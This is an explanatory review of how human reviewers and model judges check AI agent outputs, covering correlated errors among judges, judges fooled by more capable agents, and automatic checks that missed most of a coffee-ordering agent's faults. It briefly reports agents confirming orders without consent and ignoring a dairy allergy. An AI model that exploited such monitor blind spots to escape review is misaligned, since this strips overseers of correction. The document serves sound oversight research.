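# Human review of AI agent outputs: what people catch that models miss, and what the checking costs

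## What a human check is and how its value is measured

Human review of AI agent outputs means having a person check what an AI agent has done, or is about to do, before anyone relies on it. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as web search, files or a company's ordering system. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip to Lisbon might search several sites, compare prices, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. A person who checks the itinerary and accepts, corrects or rejects it is a human validator, or reviewer. When a second language model does this job, researchers call it a model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

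Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains and found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, according to the summary in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The usual justification for human review is that people make different mistakes from models and so catch what models miss. This may not hold in practice if, for instance, reviewers are overworked or prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, therefore treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct testing.

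### Approval, review and audit

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several quite different arrangements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. For the travel agent, much depends on when the person steps in.

Approval comes before an action. The agent stops and asks whether it may pay for the flight, a request known as a permission prompt. In a related design, the user takes over for certain steps. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's web agent Operator made reservations and bought tickets by itself but had the user enter login credentials and payment details. Review of finished work comes once the itinerary is complete. The reviewer can see whether the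 parts fit together, but the agent may already have bought a nonrefundable ticket. An audit comes later still. A travel manager might examine fifty of last month's thousand bookings. It is too late to fix those trips, but the sample gives an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes and on what.

Ghanem argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) that most disputes about "human oversight" come from confusing two approaches. In one, people approve each action. In the other, they set limits in advance, then supervise and audit a sample. People also respond differently to different kinds of checks. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval but only 3% of its individual permission prompts. These rates do not show which rejections were right, and plans may simply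 give people more to object to.

### Misses, false alarms and the trouble with agreement

Recall is the share of real errors that a checker catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings and 50 contain an error. A reviewer who flags 40 of the faulty bookings and 95 of the 950 correct ones has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Although this reviewer is fairly good, most of the flagged bookings are correct, because correct bookings are so much more common.

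Recall means little without the false alarm rate. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that a checker who rejects everything detects every error. A simple correction is the net detection rate, which is recall minus the false alarm rate. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and the reviewer above scores 0.7. The correction is imperfect because a single figure can't easily separate willingness to flag work from ability to tell good work from bad. In one of Gan and Gan's numerical illustrations, an organization that tolerates false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5% raises its recall from 21.5% to 50.6%, and its net detection rate from about 0.17 to 0.31, with no gain in anyone's skill.

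Checking also takes reviewers' time, and an agent's accuracy poorly predicts how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

Many studies report agreement with human ratings rather than recall or false alarms. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which experts rate a convenient sample, researchers compare those ratings with a model judge's, and the model does all later rating if agreement passes some threshold. But a checker that approves all 1,000 bookings in the example agrees with the truth 95% of the time without catching any errors.

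Statistics more careful than raw agreement help only partly. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating agents, calls its model judge reliable based on a Cohen's kappa between 0.84 and 0.92. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it penalizes a judge that approves everything, but it still counts misses and false alarms together. The researchers also counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree among themselves, pooling their ratings into one label can make a model judge appear to match or surpass people.

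*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) compares human and model checks on pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. The creators of the pairs had labelled one sentence in each as acceptable, and about 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. On 19 pairs, at most half of those people chose the sentence labelled acceptable, so those labels looked doubtful. Tang and Qu then asked three language models to choose the better sentence and compared the answers with the majority view among people whose judgments were held back for scoring. The models agreed with that majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, and a single human judge agreed on only 86.9%. Yet the single judge caught 47% of the doubtful labels, while the models caught between 9% and 20%.

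This is a good argument against relying on agreement, but much weaker evidence that people are better checkers. There were only nineteen doubtful labels, and the other people also rejected only 16% of the labels that the single judge flagged. In a larger French set with 112 doubtful labels, the gap nearly closed, with the models catching 38% to 46% and one judge 50%. The people also define the right answer here, which may favour a human checker.

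A better way to measure a check is to use errors whose location is already known. Researchers can plant faults in otherwise good work, mix in clean items, and count detections and false alarms separately. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) does this for research claims and also records whether the checker found the planted fault or rejected the work for some other reason. This distinction mattered when the paper compared a model judge with and without a calculator. On the evidence packets that both versions completed, the one with a calculator found slightly more of the planted faults (318 against 307) but reached fewer correct verdicts (383 against 415). However, planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes agents actually make.

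### The argument for an independent check

Nobody needs a second checker to be better than the first. It is enough that the second catches some of what the first lets through. Let m1 and m2 be the shares of errors that two checkers miss. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = m1 · m2 + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two sets of misses coincide. It is zero if the checkers miss errors independently, positive if they tend to miss the same ones, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. Errors that two checkers tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors.

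Take 100 faulty bookings. A model judge misses 20 of them and a person misses 30.

| How the misses overlap | Both miss | Covariance | Share of the model's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 0 | 70% |
| The model's misses lie wholly within the person's | 20% | +14 points | 0% |
| No overlap | 0% | −6 points | 100% |

The person's recall is 70% in every row, but in the second row the person catches no errors that the model missed. A checker's added value also depends on the order of the checks. If the person goes first in that row, the model still catches 10 of the 30 errors the person missed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) similarly measures a second reviewer's contribution as the chance that it catches a fault the first reviewer missed. Using both checkers can also increase false alarms. If either can reject a booking,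 and they independently flag 5% and 10% of good bookings by mistake, 14.5% of good bookings come back for rework.

Working separately does not make people's failures independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in the 1980s for software written in several versions, and Knight and Leveson later observed it in 27 independently written programs. Ghanem takes the formula from Eckhardt and Lee's work and applies it to a builder and a verifier; the algebra is the same for two checkers. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the idea to methods of finding faults, where the value of a combination depends on how good each method is and on the dependence between them.

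Language models' errors are substantially correlated with one another, according to research cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). A person with different training and experience might be expected to miss different things. Ghanem makes that argument but insists that independence is a property of a particular pair of checkers and must be measured for each pair. Independence is also easy to lose. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming a view starts to miss what the model missed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) raises the risk that the same might happen to a reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary of what it did. That survey of 63 published artifacts on agent systems found only four that clearly documented an independent validator.

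### What a person may know that a model does not

A person is most likely to miss different errors from the model when the person has information the model never received. Three kinds of information are plausible candidates, though all three are hypotheses.

One is current knowledge of the world. A model's training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff, so what it learned may be out of date. The colleague reviewing the Lisbon trip may have heard that the hotel closed last month. If people's advantage comes from current knowledge, it should shrink when the agent looks things up and disappear when the reviewer relies on the same outdated information as the agent.

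Another is what the instruction was meant to achieve. "Somewhere near the conference" is underspecified, meaning that it omits something the agent needs to do the task as intended, or leaves it open to several readings. The traveller knows whether "near" means walking distance. Ghanem stresses that a test can compare work with a written specification, but only the owner of the requirement can decide whether the specification was right. A reviewer who did not write the request may be guessing, as the agent was. Even the author's standards can change. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which describes three user studies of people checking a computer-using agent, lists subjective and changing criteria for correctness among the difficulties.

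The last is knowledge of what could happen if someone uses the output. A forty-minute connection may be fine on a holiday but too risky before a court hearing. People who know this should be especially good at catching the errors that matter most. But in the same user studies, participants working from the agent's standard log missed small errors with large effects, which gives some reason to doubt this.

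Reviewers can also have the information they need and not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarizes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them. A clearer display may not be enough to fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made people faster and more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. It is uncertain how far such results apply to ordinary work, since controlled studies in this field mostly use artificial verification tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

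### Three views of the human role

Governments have generally treated people as an essential outside check. As Gan and Gan summarize, the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems (Article 14) and that deployers assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposed an international guardrail under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Neither text specifies whether a person should approve every booking an agent makes.

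Mitchell and colleagues argue more fully that developers cannot list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release leaves gaps that someone has to cover while the agent runs. They also sharply criticize current practice, which they say wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs, partly through approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine approvals. They recommend better support for reviewers, including breaks, planted errors and a rule that people record their own judgement first. They respond to the objection that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require.

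Others draw the opposite lesson from reviewer fatigue and want automated checks to replace routine human approval. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code in August 2026. A classifier now examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The company argues that people who face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day click through them, and in its tests the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The headline of TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) indicates that the position also has support outside the AI companies.

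Gan and Gan identify a drawback of this approach that testing the classifier would not reveal. When an automated checker works well, an organization has less reason to keep its people in practice. In an illustration from their model, the organization with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. An organization with a less informative checker detects 86.8% and 75.0%, respectively. The closest real-world evidence they cite is an observational study of colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, detection of precancerous growths in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though other changes at the clinics could explain part of that fall.

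A middle position is to divide the work between people and machines. Ghanem would let machines act alone where an action is easy to undo and an independent test exists, and would keep informed human approval for severe or irreversible actions when there is time for it. People would always own the specification, answer for the results and have the power to stop the system. For grading large volumes of output, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* proposes a carefully designed subsample of human ratings, with cheap model ratings as supporting data for the rest. Both proposals depend on quantities that each organization has to measure for itself. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample will catch more than requiring approval for every action, and says this would be refuted if reviewers' catch rate held steady as the number of requests rose.

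## Paper review: whether people and models find different errors

Peer review is a convenient way to test whether people and models catch different mistakes, since both can review the same paper and their written comments can be compared. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. In one, they planted errors in papers and counted how many the AI reviewers caught. In the other, they compared AI comments on real conference papers with those of the official human reviewers. No person reviewed the papers with planted errors, so the study measures recall for AI reviewers but not for people.

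### Planted errors

The errors went into 74 papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. A program first scanned each paper for places where an error could go, such as equations, proofs and descriptions of experiments. A language model then chose among these places, wrote faulty replacements and explained why they were wrong. An automatic check removed edits that changed nothing, overlapped with others or broke the formatting. A second model used a four-question checklist to remove edits that looked like typos or didn't contradict anything in the paper. The program then inserted the remaining 3,365 edits.

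The planted errors were of four types. Surface errors are small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign. Claim errors are false statements, such as a theorem that has lost a necessary condition. Reasoning errors break a proof, for example by leaving out a case. Experimental errors are mistakes in design or interpretation, such as calling a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence. One of the researchers examined 40 planted errors by hand and judged that 33 were real errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous.

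An AI reviewer got credit only if it quoted the altered passage and a model judge agreed that its explanation identified the right problem. The simplest reviewer was a single prompt to review the whole paper. OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. The other two were 'coarse, an open-source system that divides the work among several agents, and Reviewer3, a commercial product. The table shows recall for the best version of each on a subset of 24 papers.

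| AI reviewer | All errors | Experimental | Claim | Reasoning | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| Single prompt to GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5% | 35.4% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| 'coarse with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.7% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 40.0% | 16.0% |

The strongest system caught more than 80% of the false claims and experimental errors. It did worst on the errors that look easiest, catching fewer than half of the altered signs, subscripts and numbers. Its recall also varied by field, from 91.8% in econometrics to 45.7% in computational complexity. Reviewer3 and 'coarse list only the five to ten most important problems in a paper, which partly explains their low scores. Most of the study's authors work at the university where OpenAIReview was developed.

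These figures may overstate how well the AI reviewers perform. Language models wrote and filtered the errors, and may have favoured mistakes that other language models notice easily. The experiment also doesn't provide a false alarm rate, because a comment on an unaltered passage could be wrong or could identify a real flaw in the original paper. Nguyen and colleagues gathered limited evidence on false alarms by offering OpenAIReview to the public. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and a model judge classed 38.5% of the disliked ones as false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so these votes don't provide a false alarm rate either.

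### Where people and models commented

The human comparison used 70 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences that publish their reviews. For each paper, the researchers recorded which paragraphs the official reviewers had commented on and which paragraphs at least one of three AI systems had flagged. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of paragraphs both sides flagged divided by the number either side flagged, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical choices. Suppose a person flags paragraphs 2, 5, 9 and 12, and a model flags 5, 9, 14, 15, 18 and 20. They share two of the eight flagged paragraphs, so the similarity is 2/8, or 0.25.

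The average similarity between people and AI systems was 0.23. In a typical paper, people and AI systems flagged about 7 of the same paragraphs, only people flagged another 9, and only the AI systems flagged another 15. The topics also differed. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as complaints that it lacked novelty. The AI systems wrote 61% of all comments, 68% of those about experiments, and 65% of those about formal mathematics.

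A person and a model can comment on the same paragraph but raise different problems, so counting shared paragraphs overstates how often they found the same problem. In one paper on retrieving information about named entities, a human reviewer asked what the method lost by not using a particular training technique. OpenAIReview commented on the same paragraph that the paper claimed a memory saving of "orders of magnitude" but a few sentences later put it at about 20 times.

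The study shows that people and AI systems focus on different parts of a paper and raise different kinds of concern, but not that people catch errors that models miss. Real papers come with no list of known errors, and the researchers did not determine which comments were right. Many human comments were also judgements about a paper's worth, which may be valuable without identifying any error.

The Jaccard figure is a poor measure of how much a second reviewer adds. If a person flags four paragraphs and a model flags the same four plus twelve more, the similarity is again 0.25, but the person has contributed nothing new. A low figure also doesn't show that the difference comes from one reviewer being human, because models differ from each other too. Nguyen and colleagues compared paragraphs flagged by GPT-5.5, by Claude Opus 4.7 and by a pool of cheaper models, all running in OpenAIReview.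 The share of flagged paragraphs that all three had flagged was 0.316 on papers with planted errors and 0.101 on the real conference papers. The 0.101 is not directly comparable with 0.23, because a three-way overlap is harder to achieve than a two-way one. Still, a team that wants comments on different paragraphs can get some by running another model.

### Correlated errors among models

Another model can also catch real errors that the first one missed. When Nguyen and colleagues pooled the findings of six models running in OpenAIReview, recall on the planted errors rose from 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone to 83.3%, which means the other five models caught about 41% of what GPT-5.5 missed. But the models' misses were far from independent. Each model missed between 28% and 67% of the errors. If those misses were independent, all six together would have missed less than 1%, but they missed 16.7%.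 Part of the difference probably comes from planted edits that were not real errors, which a good reviewer should ignore. Part may also come from errors that are hard for any reviewer, human or not.

Work on multiple-choice questions shows how similar models' mistakes can be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

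Some of this agreement could come from tempting wrong answers that would also fool people, but the study has no human answers for comparison. Whatever the cause, a model judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

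similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. The full version of this measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy.

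Goel and colleagues then asked nine model judges to mark free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. This is a correlation, because the researchers could not make a model less similar to a judge while holding its ability fixed.

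Two papers from 2026 estimate how much a panel of judges loses when its members make the same errors. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses model judges to check product labels for online shops, estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt are worth about 2.6 independent judges. At their average correlation of 0.36, adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 2.8.

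The panel in *SynthAVE* still outperformed every individual judge, so some of the judges' errors did cancel out. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which suggests that adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. By the same reasoning, a person whose errors were only weakly correlated with the panel's could add more than several further models. However, neither set of results includes that correlation, and assuming it is low would mean assuming that people and models find different errors, which is the question under review.

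A judge's errors also change with the agent it is judging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), model judges assessed software fixes that automated tests had already shown to succeed or fail. As coding agents became more capable, the judges accepted a larger share of the agents' failed fixes, plausibly because better agents fail in more convincing ways. When Li used a judge's error rates on an old version of an agent to correct the judge's scores for a new version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. An organization therefore can't rely on a judge's recall measured before the agent changed. The same may be true of human reviewers, whom Li did not test.

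### Blind spots passed on in training

Models can also share a blind spot because one of them helped train the other. Developers often use a model judge to score answers during training when they have no answer key. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what small models learn from such a judge. The model in training could answer a factual question or say "I don't know". It received one point if the judge accepted its answer, nothing if the judge rejected it, and half a point for abstaining. To discourage guessing, the researchers had the judge accept only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. The judge rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely to be right.

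The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. These few rejections were enough to make the model say "I don't know" on new questions after training for 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known. When the researchers blocked that phrase, the model gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had been refusing to name, so it had not forgotten them.

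Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and nothing else in the training. In a version that accepted as many answers as a real answer key would, the model refused 5% of new questions about the capitals of former states when all twelve verdicts were favourable and 90% when all were unfavourable. Isolated mistakes by a judge had much less effect. If the judge rewarded a wrong answer to one question, the model memorized that answer but behaved much the same on new questions.

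Adding more judges did not solve the problem. Four judges from four companies had similar doubts about former states, and a majority vote of five judges caused the same loss. Overall accuracy and the overall abstention rate looked normal, so a person would need to look at refusals by topic to find the problem. Someone reading a sample of answers might well notice that a model will not name the capital of the Roman Empire, although the experiment did not test this.

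### Literature reviews and research proposals

People and model judges can disagree sharply about overall quality. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers to compare pairs of literature reviews on topics they knew, without telling them who or what had written each one. When the researchers preferred one review in a pair of AI-written and human-written reviews, they chose the AI-written one 23% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then had a model judge, Qwen3-235B, compare a sample of 500 pairs, and converted each set of preferences into chess-style ratings. Human reviews had the highest rating based on the experts' votes, at 1,669, compared with 1,449 for GPT-5.2, the best AI system. Based on the model judge's votes, GPT-5.2 had a rating of 2,490 and human reviews had 310.

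The researchers suspect that the judge mistook fluent, model-like writing for quality, though they did not isolate that cause. A second model judge would not have exposed the problem. The two judges agreed on overall usefulness in 75% of cases, while the Qwen judge agreed with the experts in only 61%. The experts agreed with one another in 86% of cases, so individual taste does not fully explain the gap between the judge and the experts. The experts agreed less on narrower questions, with only 56% agreement on whether citations supported the claims and on the quality of the suggestions for future research.

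When Zhao and colleagues gave the judge relevant examples of expert decisions, along with research gaps taken from human reviews, its correlation with the experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. This might reduce the number of human ratings an organization needs, but experts would still need to supply the examples and check that they remain representative. The main results all concern reviews of AI research, and GPT-5.2 is now about a year old.

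Research proposals are harder to judge because their value may not be clear for years. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by a model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. In the resulting test, a model must predict which proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both ranked near the top on general tests of agents.

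The gap is less certain than it appears. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. The human figure depends on how it is calculated. Baig and colleagues got 77% by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in a different discussion pair. Using only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals gave 83%.

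More importantly, Baig and colleagues' 77% figure covers only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before discussion and filtering, estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53%. The test also uses human preference as the right answer, as did Tang and Qu's comparison of grammatical judgements. It shows that models are poor at predicting what these researchers favour, but not that the preferred proposals would have produced better research.

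### Physics problems with definite answers

Models do much better in theoretical physics, at least on problems with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 unpublished, research-level problems with answers that physicists can verify. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the final answer right on 98% of them, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. It had no human hints but could search the literature and write code.

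When a model this accurate disagrees with a human solution, the mistake could be in either, so a reviewer should check both. This accuracy does not establish that models now make better reviewers of physics papers, because the benchmark consists of well-defined problems, and a reviewer also has to decide whether a paper has posed the right problem.

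## A coffee-ordering agent: faults spread across a conversation

Conversations are harder to check one passage at a time than scientific papers, because every reply can look fine while the conversation as a whole goes wrong. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied such faults in an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, comparing the agent's automatic checks with human review of full transcripts. The checks caught few of the problems that the human review found, but much of the failure came from how the checks were set up.

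### The agent and its automatic checks

The agent works in English, Mandarin or a mix of the two. It searches the menu, changes the customer's cart, answers questions about products, applies dietary restrictions and places an order once the customer confirms it. A program generated the test conversations. For each one, it chose a language, a length of five to nine customer turns and one of 34 kinds of scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation.

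Each conversation went through two automatic checks. A model judge gave it a pass or fail on each of intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate gave the overall verdict, failing a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge's scores did not affect that verdict.

### What the checks missed

In one batch, human review found nine recurring problems, and the automatic checks had caught two of them, or 22%. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the review confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate failed none of the conversations. It therefore caught 0% of the defects, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 14%.

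These two figures probably describe different checks. Judging by their numbering, the conversations in the first batch are also in the second, where the gate failed none. The two captured problems therefore probably came from the system's log of low scores from the judge.

Zhang and colleagues also rated how well the judge caught different kinds of fault. It did worse on faults that took more of the conversation to recognize.

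| Fault | What a checker has to look at | Judge's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic, or reply in the wrong language | One reply | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One reply and the cart | Low |
| Item in the cart that the customer never ordered | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without clear confirmation, or clear confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent still trying to hand over to staff after the customer says "never mind" | Whole conversation | Almost none |
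| Agent loses track of which order the customer is confirming | Whole conversation | Almost none |

In one conversation of the last kind, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. A checker has to go back three turns to find out what the order was. The ratings are in words, with no counts for each row, so they show a decline but not its size.

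### The customer with a dairy allergy

The clearest example is a customer who asks what is in the cart, says they just realized they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to "go ahead and confirm anyway". If there is a latte in the cart, the agent should warn the customer that it contains milk before placing the order. The customer may have forgotten that a latte has milk in it, or may be ordering for someone else, and the agent can't tell which without asking.

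A checker has to make the same connection. If the agent replies that the order is on its way, the reply is polite and accurate. The checker can see the danger only by comparing it with the cart and with what the customer said about the allergy. The judge had no category for safety and filed the case under brand voice, and the conversation passed.

The example shows what can happen when a check has no place to record a safety problem. It gives little evidence about what the model could have recognized, so it is weak support for the idea that people are better at foreseeing what could happen if someone uses the output. A language model can also state that lattes contain milk and that allergies can be dangerous.

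### Suspected bugs that never reached the gate

The judge left a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, or 57%. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword and found that 114 were about order confirmation or the cart. No category fitted these problems, and the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice. None of the 125 notes led the gate to fail a conversation.

An earlier set of 381 conversations showed the same pattern. The gate failed 121 of them, always because the agent had not replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge wrote a note. The categories also fit the problems that mattered poorly. Of the 30 recurring problems found across all batches, 15 concerned safety, order tracking, confirmation and spending limits, or recovery from a misunderstanding, and no category covered these.

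The 0 out of 23 result is weak evidence about how well a language model can read a conversation, because the gate would have missed those defects even if the judge had described every one perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the judge often noticed the defects. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not match the judge's notes to the defects that people confirmed. Many of the notes may have been false alarms. When two people read a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, which together made 16 different conversations, or 20%. If that sample is typical of the 220, at least about two-thirds of the conversations with a note had no defect that either person would have found.

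To repair this, the paper proposes adding the missing categories, connecting them to the gate, and showing the judge how the cart changes from turn to turn. None of these changes has been tested. Connecting the existing notes directly to the gate would have failed 57% of conversations, probably too many to be useful.

### Estimating the true defect rate

A company that knows how often its checker makes mistakes can correct for them. Some flagged outputs are real defects and others are false alarms, so

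observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The travel reviewer catches 80% of faulty bookings and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. The reviewer flags 135 of 1,000 bookings, an observed rate of 13.5%. The correction gives a fault rate of (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 0.05, or 50 faulty bookings, which matches the true number.

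The correction divides by the net detection rate, so small errors can change the result greatly when the checker is weak. Suppose a judge with a recall of 20% flags 10% of conversations. The estimated true rate is 50% if the judge never raises a false alarm, 33% if its specificity is 95%, and zero if its specificity is 90%, because false alarms alone would then account for every flag. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges like theirs could understate the defect rate by a factor of three to six, but they never measured specificity and considered only values of 95% or more. They present the range as an illustration. It also mixes units, since their recall figure counts recurring problems and the observed rate would count individual turns.

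When the gate flags nothing, the numerator becomes specificity − 1, which is never above zero. If the gate has perfect specificity and sensitivity above zero, the estimated defect rate is zero, although people found 23 defects. If the gate has perfect specificity but cannot catch these defects, its sensitivity is zero and the formula becomes 0 / 0.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing gives no information about the true defect rate, which is right for their gate but too strong as a general rule. If a checker with a known recall of 80% flags none of 100 conversations, defects are probably rare. But measuring recall requires someone to look for defects in conversations the checker passed, or to plant some there.

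### How far the study carries

The evidence comes from one agent serving one brand, and all three authors work at the same company, Lumivate. The program that generated the conversations was designed to produce many difficult ones, including some involving complicated diets and cancelled orders. Real customers would probably trigger a larger share of simple faults, which the judge catches more often.

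The human review is also the standard it is measured against, so people have a recall of 100% by definition, and a real defect that the judge caught but the reviewers missed would not count in the judge's favour. The exercise with 80 conversations is a better guide to a single reader's reliability. The two readers agreed on eight defective conversations and disagreed about eight more, seven of which contained a real defect that one of them had missed. The reader who flagged fewer conversations therefore caught only eight or nine of about 15. Yet the 23 defects in the main result come from a single analyst's review.

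People may not have done all the reviewing. In the largest batch, of 160 conversations, one reviewer examined each kind of scenario and a "skeptic verifier" was then "prompted to refute" each finding. This wording suggests language models, but the paper calls the process "human-in-the-loop" and does not specify who or what the reviewers were. The reviewers raised 147 suspected issues, of which the verifier confirmed 85 and rejected 22, and the batch supplied 14 of the 30 recurring problems. If models did most of the reviewing, this batch would show that models with better instructions can find faults across several turns, and would not be evidence for a human advantage.

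The paper also does not report how long the human review took, so it can't show whether reading every transcript was worth the cost.

### What other judges miss in transcripts

Other studies from 2026 separate the judge's ability from the design of the check more clearly. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in simulated support-desk conversations and paired each faulty conversation with the correct version it came from. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left that reply unchanged. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of the conversations with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct conversations just as often, so its net detection rate for these faults was zero.

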